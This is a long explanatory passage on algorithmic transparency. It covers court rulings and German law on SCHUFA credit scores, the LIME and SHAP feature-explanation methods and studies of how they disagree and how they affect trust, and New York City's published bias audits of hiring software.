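The court ruled that an agency that considers some of the information a trade secret must give it to the data protection authority or the court handling the case, which then weighs the two sides' interests and decides how much the customer may see. National law may not exclude access as a general rule whenever a trade secret is at stake, as an Austrian provision did. The German ruling of 2014 had let the formula's secrecy prevail without weighing the interests in each case.

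The right covers only how the agency applied its variables to the customer. Someone could learn that their recent change of address lowered their score, and perhaps by how much. The judgment does not require the agency to say why it counts changes of address, which other variables it tried, or whose repayment records it used to develop the score. An authority that receives the disputed material might learn some of this, but only if the agency considers it part of the explanation and claims that it is secret.

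It is less clear who must explain the threshold. The court's suggestion about changes in a person's data works well if the "result" is the score, since the agency can calculate what the score would have been. But the Austrian customer wanted a phone contract, and to learn whether a better score would have been enough, they would need the phone company's cut-off, which the agency may not know. If the phone company rejects people automatically, it makes an automated decision of its own, and there is a good argument that its cut-off is one of the "principles actually applied". The court did not say so, however, and a company whose staff make the final decision could argue that it owes no such explanation.

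### The Federal Court of Justice in October 2026

German courts disagreed about how to apply the first EU judgment. The regional court in Bayreuth presumed that a company that pays for scores relies strongly on them, unless someone shows otherwise (*Scoring als automatisierte Entscheidung im Einzelfall*, 2025). The appeal court in Munich turned down a claimant who had not pointed to any decision based on the score (*Kein Unterlassungsanspruch gegen automatisiertes Scoring*, 2025). The appeal court in Bamberg held that producing a score or passing it on is not enough to support a claim (*Keine Ansprüche gegen Auskunftei aufgrund der automatischen Erstellung eines Score-Werts*, 2026).

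Four people asked SCHUFA how it calculated their scores. *SCHUFA-Auskunft* (Schebitz, 2026) lists what SCHUFA had already given them: the scores it had sent to companies in the previous twelve months, rating levels, probabilities of payment, and the types of data it had used, with the risk of default for each. An appeal court in Dresden ordered SCHUFA to explain more. On 21 October 2026, the Federal Court of Justice overturned the Dresden court's rulings, at least in part, and sent the cases back.

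According to Nicolas (2026), in *SCHUFA-Urteil*, the judges reasoned that SCHUFA must explain a score only if it was decisive in something serious, such as the refusal of a contract. The claimant has to prove this, but a court will presume that the score was the reason if SCHUFA sent it to a company and the company turned the person down soon afterwards.

The presumption is sensible because refused customers cannot see how the company made its decision, so a strict standard of proof would have made the right almost worthless. But it doesn't help people who unknowingly got a contract on worse terms, because they have no refusal to cite.

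The judges also found that SCHUFA's 2023 letters would be inadequate wherever the right applies. They left the Dresden court to decide how much detail an adequate letter needs.

### Twelve criteria and 999 points

By then SCHUFA had replaced its base score. *SCHUFA Group revenue grows again in 2025*, published by BIIA, a trade association for business information companies, reports that the new score launched on 17 March 2026 and that SCHUFA's online services had gained more than 900,000 new users by 20 April. The new score runs from 100 to 999 points and uses twelve criteria, which BIIA says were chosen from 250 possible ones. SCHUFA calls it the "world's first completely transparent score" for credit checks.

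The score is the sum of the points for each criterion. Fiedler (2026) reported in *Neuer SCHUFA-Score* on the day of the launch that consumers can see the criteria and work out their own score. Previously, they had a simulator that used only some of the criteria, according to Hamburg's consumer advice centre, Verbraucherzentrale Hamburg.

Expatica, a website for foreigners living in Germany, lists most of the twelve criteria. They include payment defaults, the age of the oldest bank account and oldest credit card, time at the current address, recent enquiries about accounts and cards, instalment loans from the past year, and the time left on current loans. Having no payment defaults is worth up to 264 points. The age of the oldest bank contract is worth up to 69, according to *SCHUFA 2026 update*, a guide by the money transfer company Profee.

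These figures help explain one complaint. vzbv describes a man from Lower Saxony who had more than 300,000 euros available and no debts, but only 695 points, 304 short of the maximum. Savings earn no points. If SCHUFA had no payment default on file for him, he received all 264 points for that criterion and lost the 304 on the other eleven. He could have lost at most 69 of them on his oldest bank contract, so he would have lost at least 235 on the remaining ten criteria, such as credit cards, loans and his address. With the full table he could complete this calculation himself, which nobody could have done with the old scores.

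SCHUFA states its variables and weights but says less about why it chose them. The company answers common criticisms on its website, but it does not appear to have published which of the other 238 possible criteria it tested, how much accuracy it gave up by using only twelve, or which past customers' data it used to set the points. Consumers cannot test these choices either. They can enter a longer tenancy and see the total rise, but they cannot find out whose scores would be higher or lower if SCHUFA had left tenancies out.

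### Rules that people understand and reject

vzbv analysed complaints about the new score that German consumer advice centres collected from March to May 2026. The centres record striking cases in detail, so their notes can't be used to estimate how common such cases are.

Some of the complaints are about missing information. People whose rating had dropped from "excellent" to "acceptable" asked SCHUFA which factors had caused the drop and received general replies or none. One man wanted to correct his recorded move-in date. SCHUFA asked for an official certificate of residence, which he would have had to pay for, and did not tell him where the wrong date had come from.

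Others knew which rule had lowered their score and thought it absurd. A customer who regularly compared prices lost points for changing providers. Another asked what his flat had to do with his finances. A 22-year-old objected that he was too young to have an old account or a long tenancy.

Selbst and Barocas would call these rules nonintuitive rather than inscrutable. Publishing the points table made the score easy to follow, but people still could not see why a loyal bank customer should be more likely to pay a phone bill. There may be good statistical evidence for this link. But data protection rules can also stop an agency from using a contract for long after it ends, so someone who closes a 15-year-old account to avoid fees may lose the points for those 15 years. SCHUFA says it is working on solutions for people who switch contracts.

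vzbv concludes that the complaints reveal structural defects in the fairness and clarity of scoring. The evidence supports this better for clarity. The 22-year-old may be right that his age is held against him, but judging whether this is unfair would require the default rates of young people with and without long credit histories, and the complaints contain nothing of the sort.

### The score the lender uses, and the line it draws

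SCHUFA's promise that consumers and companies now see the same score holds only for companies that have switched to the new score. SCHUFA's *Are all corporate customers already receiving the new score* puts these at about 25% of the companies that used its industry scores, including eight of its 100 largest score customers. SCHUFA expects about 50%, and 25 of the largest 100, by the end of 2026. Banks generally have to notify their supervisor and get its approval before they switch. A person who calculated their score correctly this year could therefore still have been refused based on an older score with secret weights.

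SCHUFA's other scores will remain. In September 2026 the broadcaster NDR and the newspaper *Süddeutsche Zeitung* reported that SCHUFA runs further models beside the public one. Hesse's *Neuer Schufa-Score* (2026) mentions a separate score for mortgages. Rhein-Zeitung's *Schufa verteidigt neuen Score gegen Kritik an Intransparenz* (2026) adds that companies can ask for additional credit data, and that SCHUFA rejects the accusation of secrecy. A lender may understandably want a more detailed forecast before lending someone several hundred thousand euros. But the claim of complete transparency then applies only to the public score, and a homebuyer who studies its twelve criteria may be studying a different score from the one the lender uses.

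Even where the lender uses the public score, SCHUFA's table shows only how the points add up, not how many the lender requires. Companies don't normally publish their thresholds, but suppose one phone company accepts customers with at least 650 points and another requires 720. The man with 695 points would get a contract from the first but not the second, although SCHUFA had given both the same score for the same reasons. He would need 25 more points, but would know only that he was refused. He might cancel a useful credit card application or put off moving house to gain points he doesn't need, or give up when he was close.

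SCHUFA cannot tell consumers what score they need by publishing more about its own model, because it does not set the cutoff. The first question the consumer federation vzbv wants lawmakers to settle is how consumers can find out how scoring affects whether they get a loan or a phone contract.

### Germany's new scoring law

A new section of the Federal Data Protection Act, § 37a, has applied since 20 November 2026. A parliamentary committee added it to a consumer credit bill, and the committee's report, Deutscher Bundestag's *Beschlussempfehlung und Bericht des Ausschusses für Recht und Verbraucherschutz* (2026), contains the text. The section permits scoring under Article 22 on certain conditions, some of which take choices away from the agencies.

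One condition is that scores may not use a person's age, sex, name or address data, information from social networks, payments into and out of bank accounts, or especially sensitive data such as health records. Bitkom (2026), the association of the German digital industry, objected to the lack of any exception for address data. The ban seems to threaten one of SCHUFA's twelve criteria, since an agency cannot count the years someone has lived at an address without using address data. If SCHUFA drops this criterion, it will have to redistribute the points, and some people's scores will change even though they have done nothing different. The ban on age is easier to satisfy formally, but the age of a person's oldest credit card still carries some information about the person's age, since no 22-year-old can have held a card for 15 years.

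The law also restricts which unpaid bills an agency may count. If no court has confirmed the debt and the customer has not acknowledged it, the company must normally have sent two written reminders, the first at least four weeks earlier, and warned the customer that an agency might record the debt. If the customer received the first reminder on 1 March, the agency could count the debt from 29 March at the earliest. It may not count the debt under this rule if the customer disputes it. Lawmakers thus set part of the definition of a default in public, where industry and consumer groups could argue about it.

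Anyone may now ask the agency that produced a score for the data and criteria it used, the weights of the criteria and categories that most influenced the score, how informative the score is about them, and the scores it has produced and who received them. The agency has to keep this information for a year. A submission on an earlier draft, published by the Deutscher Bundestag, called for disclosing the weights of the five most important criteria so that people could connect the answer to something they had done, but the final text doesn't specify how many weights must be disclosed.

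As worded, this duty applies even without a refusal, so it goes further than the October ruling. It also covers every score of this kind, which should include the mortgage score, though vzbv is less sure that the law reliably covers all external scores. According to the position paper in the lobby register, the 2023 judgment allows Germany to regulate credit scoring only where a score strongly influences the decision. If courts agree, people who cannot show such influence might lose the wider right again.

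The agency must be able to prove, with recognised statistical methods, that the data it uses matter for the prediction. It does not have to send that proof to the person scored, list the variables it rejected or explain why it rejected them. The duty to disclose weights falls on whoever creates a score, so a phone company that buys one has no duty under this provision to reveal its cut-off. The customer can contest the company's decision and have a person review it, and may get the contract that way without learning the cut-off.

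## Feature explanations: what experiments show they can and cannot convey

SCHUFA's public score is a sum of points, so anyone with the points table can work out how each factor affected their score. Many machine learning models have no such table. A random forest, for example, combines hundreds of decision trees, and the effect of an applicant's income depends on the rest of the application. To find out what mattered in one case, developers often run separate software that produces a feature explanation, typically a list of inputs with a number for each. Developers can use LIME and SHAP, two of the most common methods, without looking inside the model, because the software only needs to feed it altered cases and record the results.

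### How LIME explains one case

LIME dates from *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016). Suppose a lender wants to know why its model rated an applicant as risky. LIME makes thousands of altered copies of the application, with a higher income in one and a shorter job history in another, and runs the model on each. It gives the most weight to the copies that most resemble the real application. It then fits a simple formula, usually a weighted sum of a few inputs, that reproduces the model's answers for those copies as closely as possible. The weights in this formula are the explanation. In symbols, LIME looks for the formula g that minimises

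L(f, g, πₓ) + Ω(g)

Here f is the lender's model, πₓ measures how close each copy is to the applicant x, L is g's error in approximating f near x, and Ω is a penalty for g's complexity.

Whoever runs LIME decides how to alter the copies, how quickly a copy's weight falls with its distance from the original, and how many inputs to list. Because the alterations are random, two runs on the same applicant can give the inputs different weights. If the model's output changes abruptly near the applicant, no weighted sum will imitate it well. Ribeiro and colleagues suggest measuring how well the weighted sum fits and showing the user the result.

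### How SHAP divides a prediction

Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, took a rule from game theory for dividing a team's winnings among its members and applied it to predictions. Their method, SHAP, compares a person with a baseline, such as the average applicant, and divides the difference between the two outputs among the inputs. Input i receives the credit

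φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

The sum runs over every group S of inputs that leaves out i, and n is the number of inputs. In the simplest version, v(S) is the model's output when the inputs in S have the person's real values and all the others have baseline values.

Researchers have proposed this calculation for American refusal notices. It replaces the baseline case's inputs with the real person's, one at a time, and averages the change that input i makes over all possible orders. The fraction in the formula is the share of orders in which exactly the inputs in S come before i.

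Lundberg and Lee showed that only one way of dividing credit among a model's inputs meets three conditions. The credits must add up to the difference being explained, a missing input must get no credit, and an input must not lose credit if the model changes so that the input contributes more. But this result holds only after someone has decided what the model should assume about a missing input.

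A risk score might be 2a + b, where a is the number of missed payments and b is the number of recent loan applications. A person with a = 3 and b = 4 scores 10. For a weighted sum like this, SHAP multiplies each input's weight by the input's distance from its baseline value. The table uses two baselines, which could be the averages of two groups of past borrowers.

| Baseline (a, b) | Baseline's score | Credit to missed payments | Credit to loan applications |
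|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | 3 | 2 × (3 − 1) = 4 | 4 − 1 = 3 |
| (2.5, 0) | 5 | 2 × (3 − 2.5) = 1 | 4 − 0 = 4 |

Both rows are correct, because the credits add up to 7 in one and 5 in the other, which are the differences between 10 and the two baseline scores. Yet for the same model, person and method, the lender will give "missed payments" as the main reason if it uses the first baseline and "loan applications" if it uses the second.

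A further choice arises when inputs are related. Suppose a model uses only income, but everyone in a given postcode earns the same. One version of SHAP replaces missing inputs with baseline values regardless of the other inputs, and it gives all the credit to income. Another version estimates what the model would predict given what is already known about the person. Since the postcode reveals the income, this version gives half the credit to the postcode. A resident who asks whether the postcode counted will get a different answer from each version, and both answers are defensible. Sarpong and Commey (2026) explain in *Local Additive Feature Attribution* that the two versions agree only when the inputs are independent. They conclude that no method of this kind is free of assumptions, and they propose a ten-item checklist so that researchers at least report theirs.

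Engineers can also change an explanation by changing how they record an input. Patel (2026), in *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations*, trained a random forest on 1994 US census data to predict whether people earned more than $50,000. Without changing the model, Patel then replaced exact ages with the midpoints of three, five or ten age bands and explained the predictions for 120 people. The predicted class changed for at most 5.8% of them. But depending on the bands, between 45% and 94% kept the same predicted class while the credit SHAP gave to age changed by a large amount.

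The ranking of the inputs barely changed, and the top three typically stayed the same. This choice would therefore not change a notice that lists the main factors, but it might change one that gives an amount for each factor. Patel notes that the model received different ages, so there was some reason for the explanations to change. LIME's weight for age changed by more than its random variation in only two of six comparisons, but this is partly because LIME varied more from run to run.

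### When explanations disagree

Different methods can explain the same prediction differently. Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) interviewed 25 data scientists at American technology and financial companies for *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*. Twenty-two said they almost always used several methods on the same prediction, and 21 had often seen the methods conflict. One recalled two explanations of the same loan denial, one in which a bankruptcy counted towards denial and another in which it counted towards approval.

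The team then compared six methods, including LIME and SHAP, on data about criminal defendants, loan applicants, news articles and photographs. For a neural network with seven inputs about each defendant, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods ranked the inputs in roughly opposite orders for some defendants. For news articles, most pairs gave the same rank to fewer than a tenth of the most important words. But LIME and SHAP agreed closely about which parts of a photograph mattered, with a rank correlation of 0.90 (1 means identical rankings).

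In the last part of the study, 25 academics and practitioners saw pairs of explanations for the same defendant and said which they would rely on if the two disagreed. About a third of their reasons concerned a method's theory or how recent it was, and another third were that one explanation better matched their intuition. The paper's finding that 86% had no principled way to settle disagreements comes from only 14 people, of whom seven used personal rules of thumb and five had no answer.

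Later research has explained these disagreements better than it has removed them. *GRANITE* (2026) traces them to differences in how methods treat inputs that affect the output jointly and inputs that are related to each other. It reduces disagreement by dividing the data into regions where these effects are small. *XALIGN* (2026) compared LIME with two forms of SHAP on a German credit dataset. The methods showed similar patterns for the main factors, such as the length and size of the loan, but sometimes differed on whether a given value raised or lowered the risk. Sarpong and Commey argue that methods which compute different quantities should not be expected to agree, and that asking which one is correct usually makes no sense until someone has chosen the assumptions. This is a fair reply to a researcher, but an applicant who receives one explanation does not know that there were others.

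Using the same explanation method everywhere would not make explanations consistent. *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (2026) used only SHAP to compare models that made the same predictions, and found that the explanations still differed with the type of model. A lender that replaced its model could therefore refuse the same person again for a different stated reason. Agreement between methods also does not prove that they are right. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) describes a way to train models so that explanation methods agree more, and the developer controls the amount of agreement.

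### Empty explanations and trust

Companies and regulators often hope that explanations will help people trust a system when it deserves trust. Much of the worry that they won't goes back to a 1978 experiment at a library copying machine. When a researcher asked to go first with a few pages without giving a reason, 60% of people agreed. When the researcher claimed to be in a rush, 94% agreed, and 93% agreed when the researcher gave only the empty reason of having to make copies.

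Eiband, Buschek and colleagues (2019), in *The Impact of Placebic Explanations on Trust in Intelligent Systems*, ran a similar experiment with an app that recommended meals. They divided 30 people into three groups of ten, which got no explanation, an empty one or a detailed one. One empty explanation said that the app needed personal details "because they are necessary for the algorithm". Two people without an explanation agreed that they trusted the algorithm, compared with nine who got empty explanations and all ten who got detailed ones. The app also recommended a salad for someone who disliked salad. Nobody without an explanation chose it, but four people in each of the other groups did. Groups of ten are too small for firm conclusions. The detailed explanations were not really true either, since the researchers had simulated the recommendations.

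Other early experiments found the opposite. In *How model accuracy and explanation fidelity influence user trust* (2019), explanations lowered people's trust in the most accurate of several classifiers and made no difference to their trust in the worst one. Nourani, Kabir and colleagues (2019) found, in *The Effects of Meaningful and Meaningless Explanations on Trust*, that people underestimated an image classifier's accuracy when its explanations made little sense to a human. In *My, my, how can I resist you?*, by Spillner, Ringe and colleagues, people guessed whether Eurovision songs had won or lost, and fewer of them followed the AI when it came with a bogus explanation. A poor explanation can evidently make people less willing to trust or follow a system if they notice that it is poor.

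Larger and newer studies mostly find that explanations raise trust. Atf and Lewis (2025), in *Is Trust Correlated with Explainability In AI?*, combined 90 studies and found a moderate positive link between explainability and trust. The *Preliminary Quantitative Study on Explainability and Trust in AI Systems* (2025) reported a loan-approval experiment in which average trust was 2.98 without an explanation, 3.51 with a basic one and 4.22 with an interactive one. Novices were influenced most. But trust is useful only if it matches the quality of the advice. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025), a preregistered experiment, found that explanations written by a language model made people rely more on its answers, including wrong ones. People relied less on wrong answers when the explanation contained inconsistencies.

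The clearest recent test of empty explanations is *Beyond Satisfaction* (Shymanski, Brue and Sen, 2025), which measured both how people rated explanations and how much the explanations helped them. In the study, 189 people chose the best age for claiming a US Social Security pension in invented cases. After each practice case, a third got a useful explanation, such as that people who live long should claim later to get higher monthly payments. Another third got an empty one, such as that claiming at 70 brings the most money in the long run, and the rest got none. In a later test without help, the average error was 2.52 years after useful explanations, 3.05 after empty ones and 2.87 after none. Yet people rated the assistant about equally whether its explanations were useful or empty. Contrary to the older account, empty explanations did not make people more satisfied with their practice than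 no explanation did.

The researchers wrote those explanations by hand. *Quality Without Usefulness* (Lukassen, Herrmann and colleagues, 2026) instead tested text that language models had written about SHAP results for forecasts of a household's electricity use. The readers were two language models standing in for people. The text did not improve their accuracy on any of five tasks. In one task, readers who had the SHAP figures and the forecasting model's error statistics judged the size of a forecast's error correctly 41.7% of the time, and 39.2% of the time when they also had the text. Across the experiments, readers with text reported more confidence, and a comparison with empty text suggested that the presence of text mattered more than its content. The study is a good reason to repeat the tests with human readers, but it is weak evidence about how they would behave.

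*Can AI Help Explain AI?* (2026) found that adding text by a language model to charts of explanations raised study participants' trust and their feeling of understanding. But people can feel that they understand a model without being able to predict what it will do, so an agency that surveys people about its explanations may learn that they are satisfied but not whether they can use what they were told. *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (2026) recommends requiring some effort from users before they trust a system, for example by asking them why a recommendation might be wrong before they accept it.

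### Unfaithful explanations and silent ones

Most of this research concerns explanations that may be unfaithful, meaning they misdescribe what the model does. LIME's weighted sum may fit the model's behavior badly, or its random sampling may produce an unusual result. People can also design explanations to mislead. Better methods can reduce these problems, and developers can check an explanation by changing an input and seeing whether the output changes as the explanation implies.

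An explanation can also be perfectly faithful and leave out the choices that decided the outcome. With a baseline of (1, 1), SHAP gives the person with 10 points the same credits of 4 and 3 whether the lender refuses people with 9 or more points or only those with 12 or more. Even a perfect SHAP analysis of the American health-care algorithm would not have shown that the score was a forecast of cost.

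The defendant data in Krishna and colleagues' study provide another example. Their neural network predicted whether COMPAS, a commercial risk algorithm, had rated a defendant as high-risk, not whether the defendant would commit another crime. One of its seven inputs was whether the defendant reoffended in the following two years. The researchers told their participants this, but someone who saw only the charts, with bars for inputs such as age and earlier offences, could easily have thought they explained a prediction of reoffending. None of the six methods could have corrected that impression, because they all start from the finished model.

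Sometimes an explanation does lead back to a choice people made earlier. Ribeiro and colleagues examined a program that sorted messages from online discussion groups into those about Christianity and those about atheism. It correctly sorted 94% of the messages it had not seen, but LIME showed that it relied on words such as "Posting", which has nothing to do with religion. The word appeared in 22% of the training messages, and 99% of those were about atheism. The program had learned a quirk of how someone had collected the data, which the accuracy figure did not reveal.

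The method worked because anyone could see that "Posting" was an absurd reason. The health-care algorithm's inputs all looked sensible, so the same method would not have exposed the fault in its target variable.

### Models simple enough to read

In 2019 the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argued that, for high-stakes decisions, developers should build models that people can read instead of trying to explain opaque ones. People can see how such a model produces each score by following its formula, so they don't need a separate explanation that only approximates the model and may be inaccurate.

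The usual objection to readable models is that they are less accurate. *The Algorithmic Explainability "Bait and Switch"* (Babic and Cohen, 2023) makes this objection, saying it holds in some cases, including some in medicine. For tables of facts about people, the loss of accuracy is often small. In Krishna and colleagues' tests, logistic regression was right for 84% of defendants, the same as the neural network. For loan applicants it was right 74% of the time, compared with 70% for the neural network and 75% for the best model, a random forest. With 200 applicants in the test, the difference between logistic regression and the random forest amounts to two people. Allegheny's developers likewise found that their list of weights did about as well as more complicated methods.

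Simple models can still be too long to take in. In *Explaining machine learning decisions*, Zerilli distinguishes models that a person can grasp all at once from those that a person can only inspect piece by piece. Allegheny's model, with 126 weighted variables, can only be inspected piece by piece, while SCHUFA's, with twelve criteria, is closer to one a person can grasp all at once.

Rudin's proposal does little to address what a faithful explanation leaves out. France's benefits agency uses the kind of model she recommends, yet a reader cannot tell from the model's weights alone what target the agency chose or how another target would have changed the ranking. Even the baseline problem remains, because the French odds ratios depend on reference groups.

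Readable models make such choices easier to test, because developers can quickly refit them to another target and compare the two lists of weights line by line. Both steps would be harder with a large neural network. But the test still requires an agency that wants to run it or will give the data to someone who does.

### Should the law require explanations?

Babic and Cohen oppose a general legal duty to explain automated decisions, at least with present methods. They discuss a Canadian bill from 2022 that would have required organisations to give "the reasons or principal factors that led to the prediction". They argue that software that explains a model afterwards cannot do this, because its explanations are not unique, do not guide people reliably and may not be the actual reasons for the decision. They call such software "insincere-by-design". They say lawmakers who want real reasons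 should require readable models and openly accept any loss of accuracy.

The evidence on disagreement supports the complaint that explanations are not unique. The charge of insincerity is too broad, because SHAP's credits of 4 and 3 are an exact account of the score 2a + b relative to a stated baseline. Presenting them as the reasons for the score without giving the baseline is misleading.

Feature explanations are already useful to developers. In Ribeiro and colleagues' experiments, people without expertise used LIME to pick which of two classifiers would work better on new data, and to improve a bad one by removing misleading words. Mittelstadt, Russell and Wachter (2019), in *Explaining Explanations in AI*, compare these methods to Newton's physics, which serves engineers well because they know where it stops working. An applicant who receives a list of factors doesn't know where the explanation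 stops applying, and may mistake a description of one case for a description of the whole model. Mittelstadt and colleagues would prefer explanations that people can question and use to contest a decision.

Even a rough explanation can help someone contest a false entry in their file. This is the best argument for a duty to explain, as well as for refusal notices. But the explanation has to list that entry, and explanation methods do not always agree on what to list.

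Zerilli defends simplified explanations on more general grounds. People explain their decisions by giving reasons, not by describing their brains. A judge might say that an offender seemed remorseful and that the court wanted to help the offender reform, and others can assess the sentence on that basis. In Zerilli's view, explanations of a model are often good enough if they have roughly this form and track how the model behaves.

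This is a persuasive reply to those who demand every detail of a neural network. But the judge in the example states both a belief and an aim. A list of inputs corresponds to the belief. A model's target is the closest thing it has to an aim, and neither LIME nor SHAP reports it. By Zerilli's own standard, a patient turned away from the American care programme would need to hear that the hospital was looking for people with high future costs, as well as which facts made the patient's expected costs low.

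## New York City's published bias audits of hiring software

LIME and SHAP describe how a model treated one person, while New York City requires employers that use certain hiring software to publish statistics on how it treats groups of people. The city council passed the requirement, Local Law 144, in 2021, and enforcement began on 5 July 2023. *Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024) reports that no other jurisdiction had yet required bias audits of commercial algorithmic systems.

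The law calls the software an automated employment decision tool. An employer may use one for a job based at an office in the city only if an independent auditor has tested it for bias within the past year. The employer must post a summary of the results on its website and give candidates who live in the city ten business days' notice that it will use the tool. The notice must name the qualifications or characteristics the tool will assess. A general notice on the careers page is enough. Candidates can ask for an accommodation, for example because of a disability, but the employer doesn't have to offer everyone a human review. Fines run from $500 to $1,500 per violation per day.

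The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP) enforces the law. DCWP's *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023), a set of questions and answers, lists what the summary must contain: the audit's date, the data's source, the number of applicants whose sex or race is unknown, and the number of applicants and the results for each sex, each racial or ethnic group and each combination of the two. The law does not require an employer to act on the results, even when they show a large disparity, but other laws against discrimination still apply.

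### Employers judge whether the law covers them

The law applies to software that "substantially assists or replaces" human discretion in hiring or promotion. It covers tools that screen applications at an early stage, but not tools that search for people who haven't applied. Under the city's rules, a tool substantially assists a decision if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions.

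Suppose two employers buy the same software for ranking CVs. The first gives the ranking 40% of the weight in its decisions and each of two interviews 30%, so the law requires it to have the software audited and to notify candidates. The second weights all three equally and never uses the ranking to overrule the interviewers, so the law does not apply to it. Outsiders cannot see these weights, and candidates have no formal way to challenge the employer's judgement.

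To be covered by the law, software must also determine the weights of its inputs itself. For *Auditing Work*, Groves, Metcalf and colleagues (2024) interviewed 17 auditors and other experts and analysed the public comments on the draft rules. They point out that this requirement excludes a formula whose weights people set by hand, even if those people intended to discriminate. The law therefore leaves out the tools in which human choices determine the score most directly.

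Employers and software companies had feared that the law would cover too much. Brad Schneider, a consulting executive, complained in DCWP's *Public Comments Proposed Rules Related to Automated Employment Decision Tools* that it could "include virtually any test". Civil society groups feared it would cover too little. They asked the department to drop the words "substantially assist", which they expected employers to use to exempt themselves. The department kept the words, as industry had wanted.

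### The impact ratio and the scoring rate

The main figure in an audit is the impact ratio:

impact ratio = rate for a group / rate for the group with the highest rate

For a tool that selects candidates, the audit compares selection rates, the share of each group that the tool moves forward. In an example in *The Rules of the City of New York*, a tool selects 667 of 1,390 men (48%) and 555 of 1,181 women (47%), so the ratio of the women's rate to the men's is 0.98. Local Law 144 sets no minimum ratio, but federal regulators have generally treated a ratio below 0.8 as evidence of possible discrimination, a rule of thumb called the four-fifths rule.

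Many tools only produce a score, and the employer decides which scores are high enough. For these tools the auditor uses the scoring rate, which Mufson, Moss and Lamm (2023), in *10 Ways NYC AI Discrimination Rules May Affect Employers*, quote as the rate at which people in a category "receive a score above the sample's median score". This is the share of a group that scores in the upper half of the sample. An employer with hundreds of applicants for a few jobs will interview far fewer than half of them, so its cutoff may be well above the median.

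In this invented example, a tool scores 100 candidates from group A and 100 from group B, and the employer interviews the top 20.

| Cut-off | Group A | Group B | Impact ratio for B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Above the median (top 100) | 52 | 48 | 0.92 |
| Top 50 | 29 | 21 | 0.72 |
| Top 20 | 14 | 6 | 0.43 |

The employer can publish a ratio of 0.92, which is above 0.8, and then interview 14 people from group A and 6 from group B. The auditor has made no mistake, because the rule requires only the first row.

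The difference will often be smaller than this. If both groups' scores followed bell curves of equal width, 52 and 48 above the median would mean about 11 and 9 in the top 20. A split of 14 and 6 is more likely if group A has more very high and very low scores. It could also be luck, since drawing 20 names at random would give a split at least this uneven about one time in ten. The top 20 can even be more balanced than the top half, and then the published ratio makes the employer look worse than it is. A reader who has only the scoring rate cannot tell which of these is true.

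Audits can report results at more than one threshold. In *Auditing the Audits*, Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) collected the 116 audits they could find from July 2023 to early November 2024. Some gave results for the same tool and data at several thresholds, and the selection rates sometimes differed between thresholds. But employers set their own thresholds, so a reader would still need to know which one applied to the job.

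### What the summary leaves out

Another example in the city's rules is a tool that scores applicants for "culture fit". About 64% of Hispanic or Latino applicants score above the median, compared with 37.5% of White applicants, a ratio of 0.58. The summary shows that scores differ between groups, but not what "culture fit" means. The model might predict a manager's rating, how long someone will stay, or how closely an applicant resembles current staff. The summary doesn't have to specify which, or whose past performance the model learned from, or which variables the builders tried and dropped. The notice to candidates must name the characteristic being assessed, but "culture fit" would seem to satisfy that requirement.

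A reader also can't infer these choices from the ratio. Suppose one model predicts who will stay for two years and another predicts who will sell the most. Each selects ten people from group A and ten from group B, and the groups are the same size, so both models have an impact ratio of 1. They could still select entirely different people. The choice of what to predict would then determine who got every interview, but the two audits would look the same.

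Employers also have a good deal of freedom in choosing the audit's data, though the summary must explain where it came from. An employer may rely on an audit that pools data from several employers if that employer contributed some of its own data or is using the tool for the first time. The employers need not have been filling similar jobs. Suppose one selected 40 of 100 men and 20 of 100 women, while another selected 20 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women. Each has a ratio of 0.5, but together they selected 60 of 200 men and 60 of 200 women, so the pooled ratio is 1.

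Gerchick and colleagues often could not tell how much of the data came from the employer that had posted the audit. In 62% of audits they could not identify the job, which the law does not require employers to name. In 86% they could not find the date when the employer began using the tool, although the law requires employers to disclose it.

Auditors may use test data when there are too few real results, and 16% of the reports did. Some auditors generated applicants' scores with a random number function. An audit based on random scores meets the requirement to calculate ratios but provides no evidence about how the tool treats applicants.

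Missing information about applicants can matter more than any of this. Auditors are not allowed to guess a person's race or sex, and 83% of the audits lacked one or both for some applicants. The city's example leaves out 250 people whose race or sex was unknown. Among the rest, the tool selected 170 of 390 Black applicants and 412 of 797 White applicants, so the ratio of the Black selection rate to the White rate was 0.84. If all 250 missing people were Black, the ratio would be 0.51 if the tool had rejected them all and 1.27 if it had selected them all.

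Gerchick and colleagues made the same calculation for the published audits and found that 70% of the ratios could have been below 0.8. That figure assumes that everyone with missing data belongs to one group, which they don't think is likely. When they instead spread these people across groups in the same proportions as the other applicants, the figure fell to 28%.

Auditors may also omit the ratio for any category that makes up less than 2% of the data. In the city's example of a selection tool, the only ratio below 0.8 is the 0.79 for Native American or Alaska Native women. An auditor could leave it out because these women are only 17 of the 2,571 applicants. The summary would still have to give their number and selection rate, from which a reader could calculate the ratio. Small samples are a fair reason for caution, but the exemption mostly affects the same few groups every time. Wright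 and colleagues found that a fifth of the ratios in published audits were missing for this reason, most of them for Indigenous groups.

### A search of 391 employers' websites

Wright and colleagues tested whether a job seeker could find the audits. They trained 155 Cornell University students to search the websites, LinkedIn pages and Indeed pages of 391 employers for up to 30 minutes each in October and November 2023. They drew the employers at random from a list consisting mainly of companies that had hired Cornell graduates or offered many internships, so the results are weak evidence about shops, warehouses or restaurants. The students did not apply for jobs, so they could not see notices that employers send only to applicants.

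| Employers | Number | With an audit | With a notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| With open jobs in New York City | 267 | 14 | 12 |
| Without open jobs in the city | 124 | 4 | 1 |
| All | 391 | 18 | 13 |

Only 11 employers had published both documents. Even trained students struggled to tell the audits from diversity reports, privacy notices and pay audits. One employer had posted an audit but argued in a long disclaimer that the law did not cover its tool.

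About 95% of the employers in the study had no published audit, but the study does not establish that they were breaking the law. An employer without an audit might use no such software, have decided that its software falls outside the law's definition, or be hiding a bad result. Outsiders can therefore count the employers that comply but not those that don't, a problem the researchers call "null compliance." Of the 26 employers that completed the researchers' survey, 23 said the law did not apply to them. One of the other three said it used such tools elsewhere but had stopped using them for jobs in New York.

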